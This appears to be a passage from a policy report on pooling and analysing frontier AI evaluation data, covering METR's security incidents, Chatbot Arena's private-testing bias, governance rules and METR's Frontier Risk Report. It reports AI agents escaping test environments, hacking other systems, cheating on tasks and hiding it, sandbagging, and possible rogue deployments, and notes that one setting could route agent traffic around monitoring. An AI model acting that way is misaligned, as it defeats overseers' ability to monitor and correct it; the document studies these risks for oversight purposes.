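The May incident is more relevant to a shared database. METR's public transcript viewer accidentally let visitors query the database behind it, and a bug could have given them unpublished evaluation data. The database was meant to hold data only from non-sensitive models, but it also held some sensitive data by mistake. Attackers who were probing METR's systems at the time touched the faulty entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. METR took the entry point offline as a precaution and restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher later found the bug and reported it.

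METR believes that nobody stole sensitive data in either incident. This is its own account, although outside security consultants helped with the investigation. METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems, hired a head of security and expanded its logging. The access rules would not have helped in May, because someone had put sensitive records in the wrong database. A steward should therefore check the label on each record when it arrives, and give the public a separate copy that contains only public data.

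### Which uses to ban

The most important rule is that members must not train models on test items, and they should put it in writing. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement with Epoch not to train on FrontierMath. Other forum users urged Epoch to get a written one. A mathematician who had contributed problems replied that a written agreement would not be very reassuring, because nobody could easily check compliance. Still, it gives a whistleblower proof of what the company promised and creates a legal risk for the company if it breaks that promise.

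A rule that only bans training on the test problems is too narrow. A developer that has the problems can test dozens of experimental versions on them and keep whichever design scores best, which optimises for the problems even though no version has trained on them. The rules should say whether members may use test problems to guide development and, if so, how often. They should also bar members from training on rivals' transcripts and from trying to identify people in logs of real conversations.

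When a project lets developers learn from its data, how much each developer gets matters a great deal. Chatbot Arena is the best-documented example. Its operator, LMArena, now called Arena, shows visitors two anonymous models' answers to a question and asks which is better. It ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that model A beats model B is e^(β_A) / (e^(β_A) + e^(β_B)), where β_A and β_B are the models' estimated skills.

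Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million of these "battles", covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find private tests, they also collected 5,800 battles in early 2025. They identified 27 unreleased variants that Meta tested privately just before it launched Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic labs. The developers saw the scores and could choose which variant to release, but the public never saw the scores of the others.

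Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good, because each score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

The size of the effect is less certain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. If variants' scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of ten is on average about 1.54σ above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.87σ. The first gain therefore implies a σ of about 65 points, and the second about 27. The gain depends mostly on how much a developer's variants differ in score, which the simulation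 can't establish.

Singh and colleagues also found that some developers received far more data than others. They estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together got 29.7%. On their busiest days, individual Google and OpenAI models took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. Testing more variants also brings in more data. When Singh and colleagues entered three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

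Arena data can be valuable for training. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Most of the team worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing how rarely one of their own models appeared in battles.

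In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replies that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It estimates the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It adds that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and that the training experiment provides little evidence about the Arena itself because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items marked by a language model. LMArena also puts the share of open models at 40.9%, close to the 38.6% that Singh and colleagues' figures give when open-weight and fully open-source models are combined.

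The operators are right that new votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but developers still gain an advantage by picking the variant that Arena users like best. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, while Singh and colleagues consider it overfitting to one audience. Either way, the public can't judge a score properly without knowing how many variants the developer tried. The software developer Simon Willison similarly complained that LMArena's response skipped over the cherry-picking.

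The table compares the study's recommendations with later versions of the policy, including LMArena (2025), Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) and Arena's undated *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Later policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Developers still get private results and can withdraw unreleased models |
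| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose models for battles in a way that reduces uncertainty | In September 2025, higher-scoring and less certain models appeared more often; by April 2026, selection was "typically uniform", with adjustments |
| List all removed models | Public list of models retired from battles |

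Arena also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release. A developer that wants a score published before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will sell. These rules are improvements, but developers still receive conversation data from their private tests. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised them samples of up to 20% of the votes, and later versions state no limit.

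A shared evaluation database could allow private tests and still avoid most of these problems if the steward logged every submission, published the number of variants behind each released score, and gave all members the same share of any data they may use for development.

### How long to keep data and how to correct them

Long retention lets analysts reread and rescore old transcripts, but it leaves more for an attacker to steal. The retention period can differ between layers. Settings and scores can be kept indefinitely. Transcripts from unreleased models could be kept until an agreed time after the model is withdrawn from sale, and the steward could have the right to extend that period during an investigation. Access credentials should expire when the evaluation ends. European data protection law also bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, so logs of real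 users' conversations require a shorter limit or anonymisation.

Errors can affect much of a dataset, and FrontierMath is a good example of how to correct them. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch had not yet confirmed them all, but users knew to treat the scores with caution. A month later, Epoch released a second version. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. It published a list of changes and kept the first version available, so readers can tell which set an old score refers to.

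Some of the errors had gone uncorrected for about a year and a half. Secrecy may have contributed, since few people could see the problems and complain. A database with held-out items should pay independent specialists to review them, because users won't be able to find and report the errors as they usually do.

Any member should be able to report an error in any record, including a developer that thinks an evaluator has scored its model unfairly. The steward would mark the record as disputed, ask a third party to examine it, and add any correction beside the original. The original should remain because developers who could delete or overwrite disputed results would dispute the embarrassing ones. The steward should also tell everyone who has downloaded the record, since correcting the database doesn't fix analyses that people have already published.

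### Who pays, who can change the rules and what happens when a member leaves

Developers have the most money and the most to gain from a favourable result. FrontierMath shows how a single sponsor can obtain exclusive access and control over disclosure. Governments can provide funding without wanting to sell a model, though their budgets and priorities change with elections. Philanthropic funding can be substantial, as when METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but donors also have their own views and may stop giving.

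A fee set by formula, such as a share of a developer's revenue, would be harder to use as leverage than a negotiated grant. Members would pay it into a common fund and have no right to direct particular analyses. The steward should also publish contributions in kind, because an evaluator that relies on such gifts could lose them by annoying the giver. The free credits that the attacker stole from METR, for example, were worth $600,000.

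Members could let the steward change the rules alone, require unanimity or set a voting threshold. Arena's operator changes its policy itself, which is quick and allowed it to respond to criticism within months. Unanimity protects small members but lets any developer block a stricter rule. A sensible compromise is to require a majority of the developers and a majority of the evaluators, voting separately, after a public notice period. New rules should not widen access to data already deposited unless the contributor agrees. The steward alone should have the power to close access during a security incident, and should report to members afterwards.

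The database needs a rule for developers that leave, because a developer has the most reason to leave just after a bad result. If departing developers could take their records with them, the database would gradually lose its evidence of failures. Withdrawals can also affect the remaining models in rankings based on pairwise comparisons, since Bradley-Terry scores depend on the comparisons that link models to one another. Singh and colleagues argue that removing many models can break those links and make the rankings unreliable.

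Arena will not stop a test of a public model once it has begun. But if a developer withdraws access to a model within 30 days of launch, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until retesting is possible. This penalises developers that want publicity, but it would also let a developer get rid of a poor score.

A shared database should keep a departing member's scores, settings and completed analyses, and record the date the member left. The member would lose access to other members' data and destroy its copies. The steward would return or delete the member's most sensitive material, such as details of its architecture, unless that material was still needed for an investigation. The ban on training with test items would continue indefinitely, because the developer would still know the questions.

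### What laws and agreements require

Existing rules mostly concern an evaluator's access to one developer's model, which is much less than a duty to pool data. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. Providers can meet this duty by following the Code of Practice. Hurel and colleagues explain that its signatories commit to giving independent external evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources. Where appropriate, evaluators also get access to the model's internal components and to versions without safeguards. Signatories also report to the European Commission's AI Office on their models' risks. The evaluator and the regulator may therefore both see evaluation data that other evaluators never see.

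In 2025, California legislators introduced SB 813, which proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405, which proposed a state register of AI auditors. A register would help the database's steward decide whom to admit, but members would still have to decide what each auditor may read.

President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a developer that refused to show its auditor a transcript would face embarrassment at most.

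Developers that want to pool data have to consider competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated practices that restrict competition. A safety database can be lawful under both, but it creates legal risk if a developer uses it to learn a rival's release date, costs or unreleased capabilities and adjusts its own plans. Developers would also need legal advice before jointly promising to delay any model that fails a test, even if the purpose was safety, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back products.

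The access layers let members learn about common safety problems without learning each other's commercial plans, as long as only the steward's analysts can read the data on unreleased models and rivals see combined or older results. The analysts also need limits on moving to a competitor, because Charnock and colleagues point out that people who evaluate several developers can unintentionally carry knowledge between them.

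Developers already share some safety information with each other. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The agreement suits urgent warnings, such as news of a technique that defeats several companies' safeguards. Outside evaluators are not parties to it, so it does not give them the data they need to check a developer's claims.

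An international consortium of developers and evaluators could fill that gap by giving evaluators a vote on the rules and a right to the records. It would be harder to set up than an industry agreement because its members would answer to different competition authorities and privacy laws, and governments may object to sending the results of cyber or biological weapons tests abroad. The consortium could start by sharing the settings, scores and known faults of released models, which raise few of these problems, and add transcripts once members have seen how the steward handles a dispute.

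## Choosing between central and distributed analysis

Organizations that share a database don't need to put every transcript into it. Analysts can also query data that stay with the developer, work at the developer's offices, or run their own tests and compare results with other teams. The best choice depends mostly on what the analysts are looking for.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Where the data sit | Who analyses them | Example |
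|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled analysis | With one outside body | That body | METR's Frontier Risk Report on four developers |
| Remote queries | With each developer | Outsiders write the query and see only the result | Agreed code running in a secure enclave |
| Embedded analysis | With the developer | Outsiders who work inside the company | METR staff at Anthropic |
| Parallel testing | With each team that ran a test | Each team alone, before they compare results | OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of each other's models |

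Pooled analysis is central, and the other three are distributed. Real projects often mix them. For example, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that part of METR's evidence for the Frontier Risk Report came from a questionnaire that the four developers answered. METR therefore pooled the companies' descriptions of themselves as well as its own test results. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that in joint tests by government institutes, which can look like parallel testing, the institutes leading each exercise also ran models and built the analysis tools.

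A fair comparison of arrangements has to measure the same things for each: speed, confidentiality, detection power and independence. Speed is the time from asking a question to getting an answer someone can act on, including time spent on contracts and security checks. Confidentiality depends on how many extra people and computers can read the data, and on how much harm a leak would do. Detection power should be reported with the false alarm rate, because an analyst can catch every problem by flagging every run. Independence has several parts, which should be rated separately because a single overall rating hides the weak ones.

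### How much pooling helps to find rare behaviour

In an invented example, four developers each have 1,000 runs of the same test. In all four models, a harmful behaviour occurs once in 1,000 runs on average. One or two cases look like accidents, so analysts need three to recognise a pattern. If they expect λ cases on average, their chance of seeing at least three is

1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2).

This formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events that occur independently. A developer working alone expects one case (λ = 1) and has about an 8% chance of seeing at least three. The chance that at least one of the four developers sees that many is 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28%. In the pooled data, λ is 4 and the chance of seeing at least three cases is about 76%.

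The developers could get the same 76% chance of detection without moving any transcripts if each reported a count and they added the four counts together. But this works only if they all count cases the same way. If two developers miss half their cases, the expected total falls from four to three and the chance of detection falls to about 58%.

A single analyst who reads everything can apply one definition consistently, but may also repeat the same mistake. If a central analyst misses half of all cases, the chance of detection is only about 32%, barely higher than with four careful developers working alone. A scoring method can also work less well on some members' data than on others'. Adan and colleagues report that the automated judges in a 2025 joint test of AI agents were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

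Analysts can check for such differences by planting known cases among the transcripts and comparing how many each team finds. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests testing evaluators in general with the kind of proficiency tests that forensic laboratories use. Where feasible, these tests would be mixed into routine work so that evaluators don't know which cases are tests.

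Pooling also increases false alarms. Suppose the graders wrongly flag one harmless run in 5,000. If none of the models has the harmful behaviour, the pooled data will contain at least three flags about 4.7% of the time. The chance that at least one of the four developers sees three or more flags in its own data is about 0.5%. Analysts can reduce false alarms by requiring more flags, but they will then miss more problems. The table shows this trade-off, ignoring the small contribution of false flags to detection.

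| Rule for raising the alarm | Chance of finding the behaviour | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer alone sees three cases | 28% | 0.5% |
| Any developer alone sees two cases | 71% | 6.8% |
| Pooled data contain three cases | 76% | 4.7% |
| Pooled data contain four cases | 57% | 0.9% |
| Pooled data contain five cases | 37% | 0.1% |

The original comparison, 28% against 76%, exaggerates the benefit of pooling because it uses the same threshold for both. If developers working alone treat two cases as a pattern, they do almost as well as the pool, with somewhat more false alarms. Pooling is still better at a similar false alarm rate. For example, a pool with a threshold of five detects patterns more often, and raises fewer false alarms, than four separate developers with a threshold of three.

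Reading the flagged transcripts is usually better than raising the threshold. In this example, analysts would expect about five flags in 4,000 runs, four of them real. Someone could read those five transcripts in an afternoon at the developers' offices and discard the false one. They could also see whether the real cases have anything in common, which a count can't show.

Pooling helps only if several models share the problem. If one developer's model shows the behaviour four times in 1,000 runs and the other three developers' models never do, the first developer has a 76% chance of finding it from its own runs. Including the others' runs only adds false flags. Some problems do seem to be shared. Charnock and colleagues describe incidents at Anthropic and Meta in which a misconfigured test environment gave a model internet access, and the model then broke into other organisations' systems.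 An analyst with both companies' records would be well placed to notice the common cause.

Parallel testing improves detection by giving a second team the chance to notice what the first one missed. If each team has a 60% chance of spotting a flaw and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one will spot it 84% of the time. If they use the same tools and make the same assumptions, the figure could stay at 60%. Kalkar and colleagues warn that the pool of qualified evaluators is small, and that evaluators and developers' staff often share social networks and ideas about AI risk. A second team from that pool will therefore probably add less than it would if the teams' mistakes were unrelated.

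Some flaws leave little trace in the transcripts. A METR evaluator embedded at Anthropic found that changing one environment variable, a software setting, could route an agent's traffic around the company's monitoring. Analysts would struggle to find this flaw in any number of monitored transcripts, because the rerouted traffic would be missing from them.

### How long the analysis takes

Suppose data from four developers needs review, and each review takes one analyst ten working days. One analyst doing all four in turn would need 40 working days. Four analysts working at the same time would need 18, including eight to reconcile their definitions and scores.

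| Working day | One analyst | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | First review finished | All four reviews finished |
| 18 | Second review under way | Joint findings ready |
| 40 | All four reviews finished | |

The four teams finish 22 days earlier but do more work. If all four people spend the full eight days on reconciliation, the total is 72 person-days instead of 40. Reconciliation also has to wait for the slowest team, so if one review takes 25 days, the joint findings are ready on day 33. Working in parallel is no faster if reconciliation takes 30 days or more, which could happen if the teams had recorded their runs differently.

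Most of the time saved comes from having more people, which is a separate choice from where to keep the data. A central body with four analysts could also finish the reviews on day 10, and it would have less to reconcile if everyone had used the same scoring guide from the start. Charnock and colleagues similarly note that a larger embedded team can investigate several areas at once.

Where the data is held matters more for the time spent before and between reviews. A central body has to agree terms with every developer. Embedded evaluators may need background checks and company laptops, though a permanent team goes through this only once. Remote queries can start quickly if the developer has already prepared the data and approved the code, but the outsiders depend on its cooperation each time they need something new. Kalkar and colleagues give an example from outside the AI industry, in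 which Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside software company to answer data requests about its automated system. When the state auditor asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely records, which hampered later audits.

Analysts should also leave time for questions that arise during the work. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident but spent six.

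Speed matters more when the answer will soon go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its surrounding software can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. If the developers in the example all replaced their models on day 15, the four teams would already have delivered their separate reviews, while the lone analyst would have finished only one. The joint findings would be late in either case. Separate results may therefore be worth releasing immediately, marked as provisional, and reconciling afterwards.

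### What each arrangement exposes

Pooling adds a copy of the data, because the developers keep their originals. As another invented example, suppose each system holding evaluation data has a 2% chance of leaking each year. With four developers, the chance that at least one leaks is already about 8%. A pool with the same security doubles the expected number of leaked datasets, from 0.08 to 0.16 a year. It also creates a 2% chance that all four datasets leak at once. A very secure pool would add less risk, but any pool would also be the most attractive target.

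Remote queries avoid making an extra copy of the data, but their results can still reveal something about a developer's data, especially if few developers take part. If two developers add up their counts, each can subtract its own from the total and learn the other's exactly.

Embedded evaluators work in the developer's office, so the transcripts stay where they are, and the developer can require evaluators to use its devices. This reduces the risk that someone will steal an outsider's credentials for remote access. However, Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators in the office might overhear conversations about unrelated projects, and that employees might tell them about concerns they haven't raised with management. Some developers worry about employees sharing these concerns, but that is also one of the best reasons to have outsiders there.

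Parallel testing requires the least exchange of raw data. Each team needs access to the model but can keep its transcripts and test items private, except for what passes through the developer's servers.

The findings need protection too. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company under evaluation and to an oversight body. If an evaluation used confidential data from both a developer and a business that uses its model, each would get only the findings relevant to its own system. Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymized totals from many evaluations, and the public would get a short statement of the scope, result and limitations. A central body could produce those totals most easily because it would already have all the reports, but separate evaluators could also produce them if they used the same categories.

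### The parts of independence

Kalkar and colleagues, who all work for a foundation that promotes independent evaluation, argue that developers control the terms whether they invite evaluators or pay them. This is broadly right for current practice, but the terms cover several things, and evaluators can get some without getting the others.

| Part | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Can the analysts investigate a problem that the developer did not raise? |
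| Raw access | Can they read the original transcripts, or only summaries and selected extracts? |
| Method | Can they choose the tools and scoring rules, and repeat the test? |
| Conclusions | Can they report a bad result, or say that the evidence is insufficient? |
| Publication | Can they publish without the developer's consent? |
| Money | Would a bad result cost them income or free computing credits? |
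| Staff ties | Do they own shares in the developer, or come from it, or hope to work there? |

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol used a strong method, but OpenAI could have blocked publication of some of its conclusions. Raw access was a problem in METR's earlier, preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR said its setup was not robust to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can, and that it had limited information about the model. Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy organisation, cites these limitations as evidence that regulators need access to weights and infrastructure.

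Adan and colleagues studied how control over resources affected twelve African evaluation projects. One project's team designed Uhura, a benchmark that tests scientific question answering and truthfulness in African languages. But the team tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their commercial APIs and used free credits from OpenAI, and several co-authors were affiliated with a model provider. The project therefore had strong independence in its choice of questions but less in its raw access, funding and staff affiliations.

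Two other projects, Sunbird AI in Uganda and SAfriSenti in South Africa, controlled both the design of their tests and the resources to run them. Adan and colleagues rated their independence as high, although Sunbird depended on a grant and SAfriSenti on volunteers. Adan and colleagues treat a grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, because the donor can't withdraw it at will, but treat a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. No project that controlled only the design got more than a "partial" rating. This is weak evidence that controlling resources makes evaluators more independent, since the sample is small and the definition of independence already includes the ability to run and repeat tests.

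Evaluators can also depend on each other. In the 2025 joint test of agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but no record shows that it ran the models, and the scoring used the lead institutes' tools. The published documents don't show whether Kenya wanted a larger role. Canada, a much richer country, had no documented role in running models in any of the three exercises, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation.

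The four arrangements tend to have different weaknesses. A central body can choose its own method, but developers decide what data to contribute unless a contract or law says otherwise. Outsiders who query the data remotely may lose control of their questions if the developer can veto them. Embedded evaluators get the best access to raw data, but months of working beside the developer's staff may make them less critical. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' non-embedded colleagues periodically review the findings. Parallel teams can reach their own conclusions, but rival developers have a commercial interest in each other's flaws, and perhaps a reason to be lenient in the hope of lenient treatment in return.

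Evaluators can address several of these weaknesses in advance. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record their question, their method and the evidence they need before testing starts. An oversight body would check that the request was proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If the developer still withheld something important, the evaluators could report that the evidence was insufficient. This matters most when there is no arbitrator, because it prevents a developer from getting a clean report by withholding damaging records.

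Evaluators' financial dependence on developers is harder to fix. A common fund like the one for a shared database could also pay for evaluations, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the Frontier Model Forum help set one up. Evaluators would then depend less on any one developer but still depend on the industry. A government body could also negotiate access for evaluators, so they wouldn't have to keep their clients happy to get it.

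Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family hold its shares directly. They also say evaluators should not sell advice on fixing the problems they find, since the advice could be worth more than the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues add waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These waiting periods could be a problem while so few people have the necessary skills.

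### Questions that lead to a choice

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager et al., 2025) recommends first identifying who is capable of developing an evaluation, then asking which of them is most suitable. The same order works for choosing how to analyse the data, because an arrangement's independence matters only if the arrangement can answer the question.

1. **What will the answer decide, and by when?** The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method or supplement its expertise. Analysts who only supply expertise can manage with less access than those who have to confirm a claim. If harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues would give the job to whoever can do it fastest.
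2. **Is the evidence in the transcripts?** If the question is about monitoring, permissions or how staff respond to warnings, the analysts probably need to be embedded.
3. **Is the behaviour rare, and do several models probably share it?** If so, combining data will help. If it is common, or specific to one developer, that developer's own runs may be enough.
4. **Would counts be enough?** Remote queries are a good choice if everyone uses the same definition and finds about the same share of planted cases. Otherwise someone has to read the transcripts, either in a pool or at each developer with a common scoring guide.
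5. **Can the transcripts leave the developer?** Privacy law, contracts or dangerous content may rule out a pool. If the analysis needs classified information, a government institute is usually the only body that can do it.
6. **Which parts of independence matter for this decision?** A disputed result calls for a second team with its own method, so parallel testing is the natural choice. For a question about what a developer has concealed, raw access matters more.
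7. **Would anyone notice if the analysis were bad?** Thurnherr and colleagues ask whether a public body could tell that an evaluation didn't work, and how long that would take. If nobody could check the work, the analysts' own independence matters much more.

Analysts can use more than one arrangement. For the rare behaviour in the invented example, they could start with remote queries and add up the counts. If the total reached three, an evaluator could read the flagged transcripts at each developer. The developers would need to pool those transcripts only if the cases looked connected and the evaluator couldn't explain them separately.

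## Having one outside body analyse data from several developers

METR's Frontier Risk Report is the fullest example so far of one outside body analysing several developers' data together. The previous autumn, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, then combine the results into a public judgement on whether the industry runs a significant near-term risk of losing control of its AI. METR said its assessment of GPT-5 had inspired it to extend this work across the industry.

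### How METR put the report together

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also supplied non-public information, partly through the questionnaire, about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast the technology was improving.

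METR also ran its own tests. Its *Progress Report* (2026), an update for donors, lists four METR benchmarks, two from elsewhere, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour.

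METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. Finally, METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. It told them this was a courtesy, but it made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. The four companies had no right to approve the text, whereas OpenAI had that right in METR's earlier evaluations of its models. The report came out on 19 May.

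METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made these deployments highly robust.

### What the companies still controlled

The companies could not veto the report, but any of them could withdraw before approving the use of its non-public information. Because the private reports came before that approval, a company could apparently read METR's findings about itself and then decide whether to stay. METR would not announce a withdrawal, so the public can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left.

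A company that stayed could still remove or anonymise any non-public fact about itself. METR promised to point out a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits this judgement was subjective. It says companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims but did not meet that standard.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It wants future assessments, by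 itself or others, to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

METR depends on developers mainly for access, which is harder to replace than money. Its *Featured Research* page states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have provided access and free tokens. A reader commenting on the report's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right as long as taking part is voluntary, because a company that refuses loses some goodwill but deprives METR of a quarter of its evidence.

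### What the combined view revealed and hid

Some of METR's findings required private information from every participant. For example, METR found that none of the four companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them in the chain of thought, which makes monitoring the chain of thought likely to work. A single exception would have made this finding false, so METR could not have established it with data from only three of the companies.

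The finding about monitoring also relied partly on the companies' statements to METR that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR supplemented these statements with experiments on how misleading the reasoning can be and tests of how well the models perform without reasoning.

METR told donors that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it reach a conclusion without the caveats of its previous projects. METR was describing its own work, but the claim is plausible. A review of a company can cover all the models it already uses internally and be repeated on a schedule, while a review of one new model provides little information about the risk from the others.

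Pooling also encouraged some disclosure. Two of the companies' incidents became public because METR could present them anonymously. With four participants, outsiders can't easily tell which company an incident came from, although each participant can rule itself out and narrow it to the other three.

The same anonymity hid differences between the companies. METR reported that their monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A regulator deciding which company to inspect, or a customer deciding which to trust, would need to know whose monitoring was poor. An average can also reassure people about the weakest company or unfairly damage the strongest company's reputation.

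Naming the company doesn't guarantee more detail. METR later studied Anthropic alone, which took 11 weeks according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most convincing for one central estimate in that study.

One compromise would be to publish a short table of yes-or-no facts about each company, such as whether it monitors all internal agents and whether an outsider has tested the monitoring. This would expose few commercial secrets. The companies would have to agree on the questions before the assessment began, because afterwards any company that expected a "no" would object to the question.

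### How long publication took

The report appeared 64 days after the assessment window closed and 92 days after it opened. The notice period accounts for about seven of the 64 days. METR has given no dates for the other steps in its summary, but it had to prepare four private reports, get four companies' approval for their non-public facts, and write the public version. It also had to design the process as it went. A second round could therefore be quicker, though METR would still have to wait for the slowest company to give its approval.

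This delay matters because METR expected agents to become able to start much more robust rogue deployments "in the coming months". According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI's models began breaking out of a test environment on 9 July, in the incident that led to the Hugging Face attack. That was 51 days after METR's publication, and the evidence in it was by then almost four months old.

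METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. If it produced a report every six months with the same 64-day delay, the newest published evidence would be between two and eight months old. Halving the delay would reduce both figures by only about a month, so more frequent assessments would help more. METR could also ask companies to approve the facts in batches during the assessment, instead of after finishing the private reports.

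### Why the most open company can look the worst

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which METR assembled for the report and still updates, lists 44 cases in which an AI agent acted clearly against its user's intentions. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to hide this), and 25 cases involve both. The collection excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

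The incidents come from several sources, and each source favours some kinds of incident over others.

| Source | Incidents | How METR selected them | What affects the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's own tests | 18 | METR picked the most interesting from over 100 cheating solutions | METR's tasks and what its staff found interesting |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | An AI agent searched public documents for cases with enough detail | How much Anthropic publishes about its models |
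| A post by OpenAI | 3 | The same search | Whether OpenAI publishes such posts |
| Companies in the assessment | 2 | Companies shared them anonymously | What the companies chose to share |

Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, account for 21 of the 24 incidents from public sources. Thirteen concern a single model, Mythos Preview. Google and Meta contributed none of the 24. METR included every public incident described in sufficient detail, so a company that wrote one vague sentence about its agents' misbehaviour would not appear at all. The counts therefore don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often.

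This is an example of selection bias, which occurs when the way cases enter a dataset makes them unrepresentative. The number of incidents a company publishes is roughly

published incidents = actual incidents × share caught × share of those published.

In this invented example, Company A's agents misbehave less than half as often as Company B's, but Company A appears four times worse.

| | Company A | Company B |
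|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 40 | 100 |
| Share caught | 75% | 30% |
| Incidents caught | 30 | 30 |
| Share of those published | 80% | 20% |
| Incidents published | 24 | 6 |

Even if both companies disclosed every incident they caught, they would look equal, because each caught 30. An analyst also needs to estimate what share of incidents each company detects, perhaps by planting known cases in its logs. Dividing 30 by Company A's 75% detection rate gives an estimated total of 40 incidents, while dividing it by Company B's 30% rate gives 100. The analyst would also need to know how much work the agents did, since a company that runs ten times as many agents should expect more incidents.

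Ranking developers by the raw numbers would make the bias worse over time. If the press criticised Company A for its 24 incidents, Company A could improve its ranking by publishing fewer incidents or by looking for them less carefully.

The 18 incidents from METR's own tests don't depend on what companies report. But METR chose them in a quick, informal review, so they can't show how often each company's models cheat. METR could calculate comparable rates by counting every cheating attempt and dividing by the number of runs, but publishing those rates by company would conflict with its decision to avoid comparisons.

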